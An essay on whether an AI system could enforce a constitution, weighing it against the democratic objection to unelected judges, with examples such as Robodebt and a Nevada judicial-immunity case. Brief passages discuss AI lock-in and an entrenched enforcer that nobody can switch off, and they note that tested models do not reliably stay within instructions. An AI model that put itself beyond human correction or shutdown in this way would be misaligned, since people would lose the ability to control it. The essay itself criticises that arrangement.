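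In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), the American law professor Frank Pasquale welcomes software that helps lawyers and officials, but he wants identifiable people to remain responsible for decisions and others to be able to contest them. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira is stricter in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court has authority to bind anyone only if a human judge has written reasons specific to the case and can defend them. On his view, a machine's ruling on the assembly ban would have no authority, however good its reasons.

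The people who chose, trained and installed the machine can answer for it, which Tasioulas calls a vitally important point. But he distinguishes answering to everybody for a system from answering to one person for the decision in her case. This difference matters little for the 48-hour limit, since a minister who can defend the limit can also defend applying it to any suspect. It matters a great deal for the assembly clause, where the engineers may not know why this march has to stay 310 metres away.

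Tasioulas also accepts that real judges often fall short of his ideal, and that litigants may have little chance to hold them to account. He replies that human judging at least keeps the ideal possible, so people can reasonably hope for it. He also grants that better decisions could outweigh what a machine lacks, and that people should settle this separately for each use. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if a human would make more mistakes. But a suspect whom the police have held for 60 hours would probably rather be freed by a machine that explained nothing than kept in custody by a thoughtful judge who explained why.

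This suggests that Tasioulas's argument and Bickel's apply most strongly to opposite rulings. When the machine voids the ban, it overrides an elected legislature, which is Bickel's complaint, but the marchers are unlikely to demand that anyone answer for the ruling. When it upholds the ban, the legislature's decision stands, but the marchers lose a right because of a machine that can't answer to them. A country concerned only with Tasioulas's problem could let people appeal to a human judge whenever the machine ruled against them, while one concerned only with Bickel's could require a human judge to confirm every ruling that struck down a law.

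### What courts already delegate

Judges already rely on other people for much of their work. Law clerks draft many American opinions, and in US federal courts a magistrate judge often studies a case and recommends a result to the district judge. A defender of machine enforcement can ask why a machine's draft should be any worse.

A federal court in Nevada recently dealt with a claim that a state judge had delegated a ruling entirely to an AI system. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer who represented himself, had filed five motions in his family court case. The judge, Mari Parlade, denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that, according to Phillips, the heading was there but not in capital letters. Phillips took this as proof that an AI system had read the motions and that Parlade had never checked its work.

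He sued the judge, arguing that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, so she lost a judge's usual immunity from lawsuits. The court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before her, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers. Immunity covers even malicious decisions unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all.

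The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman sees no fact in the decision to support the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* (2026) points out that the court also did not decide whether a judge may lawfully use AI that way. The ruling shows only that, in the United States, someone who objects to a machine's part in a decision should appeal or ask a higher court for an order rather than sue the judge. Judges can therefore delegate a good deal and remain accountable, as long as one of them issues the ruling and another can reverse it, but in the example no person issues the machine enforcer's rulings or can reverse them.

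Defenders can also point out that a machine is easier to audit than a judge, because auditors can test it on a thousand altered versions of the same case. An audit is probably better than any hearing for finding a bias. But somebody has to understand the results and have the power and the will to act on them. Tasioulas worries that people who no longer decide cases will lose the skill they need to criticise a machine that does.

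### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people can contest a result but not the rule that produced it. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used this automated scheme to recover welfare payments it believed people had wrongly received. The amount a person could claim depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the program often spread a person's income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

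Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which the program averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore calculated that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and sent her a debt notice. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

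When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

People could appeal. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions ruled that an average did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against them or stop averaging. A person who fought her debt could win while the program used the same calculation against thousands of others. The government gave up the method in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

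In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law.

The program only had to divide by 26. It had no discretion or interests and treated like cases alike, so it would have passed several of the tests that defenders of machine enforcement favor. It failed on congruence, because the rule in the code was not the rule in the statute. A charter enforcer could fail the same way if its programmers started the 48-hour clock at the police station instead of at the arrest. Every suspect in the country would then spend a few extra hours in a cell.

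Defenders can also cite Robodebt. They can argue that a machine that compared official acts with the law might have caught the income averaging in the first week, and that no minister could have delayed it to avoid embarrassment. That is plausible, since the statute was fairly clear. But someone would also have to be able to catch the machine's own errors. An appeal body could do this only if its ruling against a method obliged the operators to correct every case the method had affected.

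### Where institutions draw the line today

Most organisations that have considered AI judges leave the final decision to a person. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the ICDR, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no live hearing. The system analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and issues. Both sides have to agree to use the system, so they have chosen their decider, like the landlord and tenant who hire a surveyor, whereas the legislature that passed the security act did not choose its own.

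Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that AI should not replace human judges. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts in December 2025 that likewise treat AI as an aid to judges. Neither document is binding on countries.

These positions also leave open how much the human has to do. A judge who approves 200 drafts a day has only formal control over the decisions. De Oliveira's proposal is more demanding, because it permits AI only where a human's own reasoning remains the legal act. A court could roughly check whether its judges do their own reasoning by counting how often they change the drafts. If they almost never did, either the drafts would be excellent or the judges wouldn't be reading them.

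### When nobody can break the rule

People have often changed the law by breaking it first. The police miss most small offences and overlook others, so those who think a law unjust can defy it long enough to be noticed. Kolt expects that AI agents that are faster and more capable than people will make perfect enforcement possible, with even the smallest breach penalised. He warns that this could end civil disobedience. People who want to challenge a law could also be punished before they can bring their case to court.

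Suppose a few hundred people plan to cross the 500-metre line so that newspapers will photograph the arrests. If cameras identify them at 501 metres and the city's transport system cancels their tickets home, there may be no photographs. A machine enforcer would partly make up for this, because it could void an unjust ban without anyone breaking it. But this helps protesters who think the ban breaches the charter only if the machine also reaches that conclusion, so it doesn't help those who think the machine's reading of the charter is wrong.

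Legislatures use a form of defiance too. In 1920 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that gave injured dock workers compensation. Congress passed another in 1922, which the Court struck down in 1924, and a third in 1927, which the Court upheld in 1932. Congress made the Court consider the question again by passing laws that the Court seemed to have ruled out. A frozen enforcer would reject the third attempt as quickly as the first. Its defenders would call this congruence, and they would be right about a section that specifies 96 hours. But people have to keep arguing about how to apply the word "unreasonably", and they need somebody whose mind they can change.

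Kolt adds that perfect enforcement would give great power to whoever controls the agents. A company could enforce the laws that suited its business and neglect the others, and an authoritarian government could use its agents against dissent.

### A constitution that never wears out

Constitutions rarely last forever, because each generation dies and the next one reads the text differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove these causes of change. Computers can copy information almost without error and store it in many places, so engineers could replace any copy that changed. They could also preserve an AI system that understood what the founders wanted, and consult it about cases the founders never imagined. An institution built this way might pursue the same goals for millions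 of years.

The argument depends on large assumptions. The AI would need to match humans at all the relevant work and stay loyal to its goals, and the institution would need enough power to keep out every rival. Models in safety tests don't reliably stay within their instructions, so loyalty alone would be hard to achieve. But a country would need much less to lock in its law of assembly for fifty years. It could do so by freezing one model and making the charter hard to amend.

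Some people would find this reassuring in the case of the 48-hour limit. Nobody could remove the limit in a panic after a bombing, and a suspect a century from now would have the same protection as one today. The danger is in freezing a generation's judgments along with its rules. In 1857, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories, partly because the Constitution protected slaveholders' property. It took a civil war and new amendments to undo that decision. If Americans had been able to build the Court's understanding of property into a machine that nobody could change, the machine would have gone on enforcing slaveholders' claims as rights.

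Thomas Jefferson thought no generation should bind the next, and in a 1789 letter to James Madison he proposed that every constitution and law expire after 19 years. Few countries have wanted to rebuild their whole government that often, but an enforcer is easier to replace than a constitution. Its commission could lapse every ten years unless voters renewed it, and if it lapsed, cases would go back to human judges. To win renewal, the people who run the machine would have to persuade the public that it had done well. This would work only if someone other than the vendor or the machine itself could turn it off.

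## What remains of the democratic objection to unelected judges

Letting voters turn the enforcer off is a concession to its critics, and a defender may think it goes too far. If a machine ruled predictably, treated everyone alike and had nothing to gain, voters would seem to have little reason to want an off switch. Nobody has shown that any existing system has all three qualities, and even if one did, some premises of the counter-majoritarian objection would still hold.

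### What a perfect machine would change

Even if the machine were fair, consistent and impossible to bribe, it would still be unelected, just as an heir to a throne with those qualities would be.

The machine would also still set aside an elected majority's decisions, though perhaps less often. Legislators who could predict its rulings would stop passing bans it would void. They would set the distance at 310 metres instead of 500, and the machine would uphold every act that reached it. It would appear to defer to the legislature, even though its interpretation of the right of assembly had determined the distance before anybody voted. A low number of voided laws is therefore poor evidence that an enforcer has little power.

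Much of the enforcer's work, though, overrules no majority. If the police hold a man for 60 hours and no statute allows it, a ruling that frees him overrides the police, not the legislature. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, attacks the power of courts to strike down legislation but does not attack rulings like this one. Almost everyone accepts that officials must keep within the powers the law gives them.

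Whether the charter settles a question depends on its wording, however good the machine is. A defender could correctly reply that after a few hundred consistent rulings everyone would know the permitted distance, and the law would then settle the next case. But the machine would have made that rule, rather than the people who adopted the charter.

Impartiality and disinterest do most to weaken the premise that the enforcer decides by its own judgment. Grudges, ambitions and favourites would no longer affect that judgment, so anyone who objected to judges only because of their self-interest would have no complaint. But the 58 legislators would still have lost to a judgment they did not share.

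Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, uses an imaginary vote-counting machine to show why equal treatment is not enough. Occasionally, at random, the machine counts every yes as a no and every no as a yes. It favours nobody, and one ballot almost never decides a vote, but Kis thinks the voters would still be right to feel insulted because the machine disregards what they meant to do.

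As for reversing the decision, a ruling is no easier to overturn because people saw it coming.

All three qualities describe how the enforcer would use its power. The objection's premises about election and reversal concern who holds that power and who can take it back, so a machine could have all three qualities without weakening either premise.

### "Why them? Why not me?"

Waldron explains why it matters who holds the power. He imagines a citizen who has lost on a question of rights and asks about the people who decided it, "Why them? Why not me?" Legislators have a fairly good answer. She had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them, and majority voting among them gives each legislator's opinion as much weight as possible while counting all opinions equally. Judges can say only that elected politicians appointed them. The machine's operators could give a similar answer, that an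 elected government bought it.

If the country ran nine models and let them vote, the citizen could also ask why the majority should win. Waldron points out that fairness doesn't justify majority voting among judges, since they represent nobody and have no personal claim to an equal say. The same is true of models. The other possible argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them.

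If each of the nine models is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. But a majority of 100 equally accurate legislators is right about 97% of the time. Both figures assume independent votes, which is unrealistic because legislators follow their parties and models share training data. Kis adds that people in very large groups have less reason to inform themselves, so accuracy may fall as the group grows. Still, the theorem favors the machine over the legislature only if each model is much more accurate than a legislator.

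Waldron accepts that being clearly better at identifying people's rights would weigh very heavily in an institution's favour. A program could easily demonstrate that it applies the 48-hour limit correctly. Nobody can score its answers about "unreasonably" in the same way, because citizens don't agree on which distance is correct, even if one is.

Waldron argues that people who take rights seriously still disagree, reasonably and in good faith, about what those rights require. A bill of rights is relevant to their disputes but does not settle them, so he would leave the final decision to the legislature they elected.

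### Tying the people to the mast

The best reply to Waldron is that the people have already decided. Suppose 70% of voters approved the charter in a referendum forty years ago. When the machine voids the 96-hour section, it puts the decision of that larger majority above the votes of 58 legislators. This is Hamilton's argument that the people outrank their deputies, except that the machine follows the people's orders more closely than judges do.

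Philosophers call the idea precommitment, and their usual example is Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors steer to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. When he begs, they leave him tied up, and nobody would say the crew has seized power. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster made the story central to debates about constitutions, but the comparison is much older. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster's second book on the subject, quotes a passage in which Spinoza likens the crew to judges whom a king has told to disregard any unlawful command from him.

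According to Kis, two features of the story explain why Ulysses remains his own master:

- He is thinking clearly when he gives the order, and he knows that he won't be when he tries to withdraw it.
- His order is exact, so the crew has nothing to decide.

A calm public may have chosen the detention clause's 48-hour limit knowing that people would demand much longer after a bombing. Ulysses' crew had to plug their ears to keep him safely tied to the mast, but the machine can process the public's demands and still enforce the limit. In this case, disinterest and faithful rule-following do answer the democratic objection, because the enforcer adds nothing to what the people decided.

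### Whether anyone is still tied

The comparison with Ulysses works only if the legislature acted in a panic. If its members passed the security act after a year of quiet hearings, where they learned that searching a suspect's phone often takes three days, then the country has changed its mind. Waldron argues that the Ulysses model can justify guarding against aberrations, but not against a change of mind in a genuine disagreement. Kis reports that Waldron also thinks a delay would deal with panics. For example, the charter could require the legislature to pass any longer limit twice, six months apart, so that a majority that still wanted it could have it.

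A bigger difficulty is that Ulysses tied up only himself, whereas nobody now under 58 was old enough to vote in the referendum. Elster came to doubt the comparison for a similar reason. In *Ulysses Unbound* he cites a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that nobody in politics tries to bind himself, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears, as Elster points out, which kept them from hearing the song and deciding for themselves.

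Lawyers call this the problem of the dead hand. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how government can rest on the consent of the governed if a convention pre-empted that consent two centuries ago. As Kis summarises it, Holmes answers that a crowd cannot decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding. Founders who set a procedure and make it hard to change therefore give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure is different from forbidding a result. Unlike a rule about how the legislature votes, which leaves every policy open, the 48-hour limit rules one out.

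In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) rejects an assumption she finds on both sides, that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. If she is right, a charter could commit people who never voted for it, much as a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties. But governments can usually withdraw from treaties, and how much it matters that past generations imposed a charter also depends on how easily living people can remove it.

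Defenders often say that voters who leave a charter unamended have tacitly endorsed it. Waldron answers that amendment usually takes more than a majority, which gives one side an advantage that still needs justifying. Under a two-thirds rule, 66 of the 100 legislators could vote to replace the 48-hour limit with a 72-hour one and fail, which would hardly show that they endorsed the 48-hour limit.

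### When the order was never given

Precommitment has a more basic problem in the case of the assembly ban. Suppose Ulysses had told his crew to let him hear the song but keep the ship a reasonable distance from the island. The crew would have had to weigh his pleasure against his safety, and the choice of distance would have been theirs. Waldron says that a society adopting a bill of rights likewise does not commit itself to any particular view of what each right entails. If nobody has decided how far marchers must stay from parliament, there is no earlier majority decision to set against the 58.

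Kis accepts this but still tries to defend precommitment. He points out that voters don't give their representatives exact orders either, but let them use their own judgment and control them afterwards, mainly by voting them out. So a people can bind itself to an official who exercises judgment, provided the official is more likely to decide well than the alternative and someone can remove or overrule him.

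He also has a reason to expect courts to decide some questions better. Suppose the governing party's leaders privately think 200 metres would be enough, but swing voters in the capital want 500. The leaders may vote for 500 because they honestly believe losing the election would do the country more harm. The marchers then lose part of a right so that a party can keep some seats, even though nobody acted from greed or malice. Judges don't face that pressure, and a single marcher can bring her case to them however few votes her group has.

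The best argument for a machine enforcer of open clauses is that a disinterested machine would be freer of electoral pressure than any judge. But that freedom removes only one source of error. Kis also requires control. He wants amendment to be hard, but still possible for a broad and lasting coalition. He also expects the legislature to revise a law that the court has struck down and try again, so that judges and legislators can gradually persuade one another. A machine that rejects each new version for the same reason cannot take part in that exchange.

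Hughes defends courts as a form of democratic participation, because people with minority views can change the law by arguing a case. Waldron had already objected to earlier arguments of this kind, arguing that people tend to go to court when they want their opinions to carry more weight than an election would give them. Even if Hughes is right, his defence applies poorly to a machine, because the more predictable its rulings are, the less anyone can achieve by arguing before it.

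### Guarding the elections themselves

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, proposed in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should protect the democratic process and mostly leave its results alone. He built on a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court decision suggesting that courts look more closely at laws where prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" keeps ordinary politics from protecting them. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes the two malfunctions Ely had in mind. Officeholders may block the channels of political change to stay in power. Or everyone may have a vote, but representatives of the majority, out of hostility, deny a minority the protection that other groups get. In a passage quoted by Hughes, Ely compares judges in this role to antitrust officials, who step in when a market malfunctions but don't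 set prices.

Ely's theory best supports a machine when the machine enforces an election date. Suppose the charter requires a general election every four years and the 58 vote to postpone the next one by a year. The charter settles the question, so a program can void the postponement without exercising judgment. Doing so also returns the decision to the voters instead of taking it from them. The 58 have little ground to complain that the program has thwarted the majority, because the election would show whether they still have majority support.

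Clear rules of this kind avoid nearly all of the democratic objection. The remaining complaint is that a fixed election date may occasionally be a bad one. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, because Parliament repeatedly extended its own term during the war. A program with a four-year rule would have forced an election campaign while the country was being bombed. The drafters could add an exception for war, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as a war, and a government that wanted to stay in office would have a reason to claim there was one.

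Most disputes about the democratic process are harder to settle than one about a date. The assembly ban looks like Ely's first malfunction, because the legislators who voted for it are the people the marchers want to confront. But marchers can still vote, publish and gather 501 metres away, so the ban's supporters can deny that it blocks any channel of political change. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) generalize this problem in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*. They argue that Ely trusted judges to referee politics because judges have no seats to defend, but overlooked their ideologies. People disagree intensely about which arrangements are more democratic, so a referee has to take a side. A disinterested machine would have the quality Ely counted on, but it would still need a standard for how close a citizen must be able to get to her representatives.

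Katyal applies Ely's theory to AI in a way that counts against making a machine the referee. She thinks AI systems can reproduce the malfunctions he described. A group missing from the training data is much like a group with no representative, and a system that learns from past decisions tends to repeat them. She therefore wants courts to review AI systems, or independent bodies to do so where lawsuits are too difficult, and she insists that the reviewer be separate from the system.

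One of Katyal's examples is a disabled woman in West Virginia whose annual Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a secret algorithm. A court ruled in the woman's favour because the vendor could not explain what the algorithm took into account. In Houston, a court reached a similar conclusion about software that scored teachers. If the vendor's algorithm had also been the final judge of the woman's rights, she would have had nowhere to take her complaint. Katyal's argument is weaker against a program that compares election dates, because such a program is not trained on past data and anyone can check its answer.

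### Four arrangements compared

A country could use a machine to enforce its charter in at least four ways:

- A checker of clear rules voids laws only under clauses that the charter lists for it, such as the 48-hour limit and the election date. It sends borderline cases to a human court. The legislature can override a ruling for five years, except on elections.
- An adviser analyses each case for human judges, who decide it.
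- A final machine court rules on every clause. Only a charter amendment, which needs 67 of the 100 legislators, can undo its rulings.
- An entrenched enforcer also rules on every clause, but from a stored copy of the charter that no later amendment can reach. Nobody can alter it or switch it off.

The last two rows of the table give the result for each section of the security act. "Objection" there means the democratic objection.

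| | Checker with override | Adviser to judges | Final machine court | Entrenched enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the norm settles | Rules only where the text gives one answer | Judges fill the gaps | Machine fills the gaps | Machine fills the gaps |
| Predictability | High for anyone who can read the rule | Varies with the judge | High until an update | Complete, mistakes included |
| Impartiality | Needs no view of the right | Several views, with dissents | One view for the whole country | One view for every generation |
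| Interests | A hidden loyalty would soon show | Judges have interests, and makers can slant the advice | Makers can hide a loyalty in open clauses | A loyalty hidden at the start is permanent |
| Agency | Instrument | Instrument in the hands of agents | Does a ruler's work on open clauses | Does a ruler's work, and nobody can stop it |
| Accountability | Legislators can override it and face voters | Judges explain themselves, and successors replace them | 67 legislators can amend | None |
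| 96-hour detention | Void. Objection fails | Void. Objection fails | Void. Objection fails | Void. Objection succeeds against the founders |
| 500-metre ban | No machine ruling | Usual objection to judges | Objection succeeds | Objection succeeds in full |

On detention, the checker is about as close to government by laws as a machine can come. The voters set the limit themselves, the program only compares two numbers, and the legislature can still insist on 96 hours if it says so openly. Waldron dislikes the Canadian override because it makes legislators look as if they are rejecting a right when they merely interpret it differently. That worry doesn't arise here, because nobody interprets a 48-hour limit as allowing 96 hours. The override has to exclude elections, because otherwise the 58 legislators could use it to avoid the voters who are meant to hold them to account.

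The drawback is that the checker does not help the marchers, who must persuade a human court or the legislature. A reasonable judge could also think the override too easy to use. If the country will want to break the limit after a bombing, an override by simple majority lets it do so when the limit is most needed. Someone who feared that more than being bound by the decisions of past generations would put the limit on detention beyond the override too, so that only an amendment could change it.

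*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication* favours using AI as an adviser that finds precedents and points out inconsistencies, while human judges interpret the law and balance rights. In the detention case, the judges should void the section, and the democratic objection fails for the same reason as before. But the suspect may wait longer, and a judge who is afraid of him may bend the rule against him.

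The machine does not change the old dispute about judges in the case of the ban. The judges' judgment still prevails over the legislature's, but they can be questioned, and their successors may disagree with them. People who agree with Waldron would not let judges overrule the legislature on the assembly clause, and would only let them declare the ban incompatible with the charter. Others would let judges overrule the legislature only if they regularly departed from the machine's advice.

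The final machine court is acceptable on detention, because the machine adds nothing to the charter and a large enough majority can change the limit. The critics are right about the ban, because the charter specifies no distance, yet the machine's view prevails over that of 58 elected members, and 34 members can keep that result in place.

Reasonable judges could differ most here. Someone persuaded by Kis might accept the machine's ruling on the ban if 60 votes were enough to amend, if the legislature could bring back a revised ban and get a new hearing, and if there were good evidence that the machine detected unfair laws that legislators missed. That evidence would have to come from cases in which both sides later agreed that a law had been unfair, and there may be too few such cases to prove much.

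**The entrenched enforcer.** Even the 48-hour limit becomes objectionable here. The machine still applies the rule correctly and decides nothing itself, but the founders' limit would prevail even if all 100 legislators and nine in ten voters wanted 72 hours. The dead founders, rather than the machine, would then rule the country.

A judge could reasonably reply that some protections should be permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. But new judges can still interpret that principle, while 48 hours is a practical compromise that a later generation might sensibly lengthen or shorten. A ban on torture would be a better candidate for permanence, although the machine would still have to decide which treatment counts as torture.

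Every premise of the objection holds for the assembly ban, and the last holds absolutely. Kis's defence also fails, because it requires that somebody can overrule the enforcer. Supporters of this arrangement would have to believe both that the machine's view of assembly is correct and that no later generation could ever have a good reason to change it.
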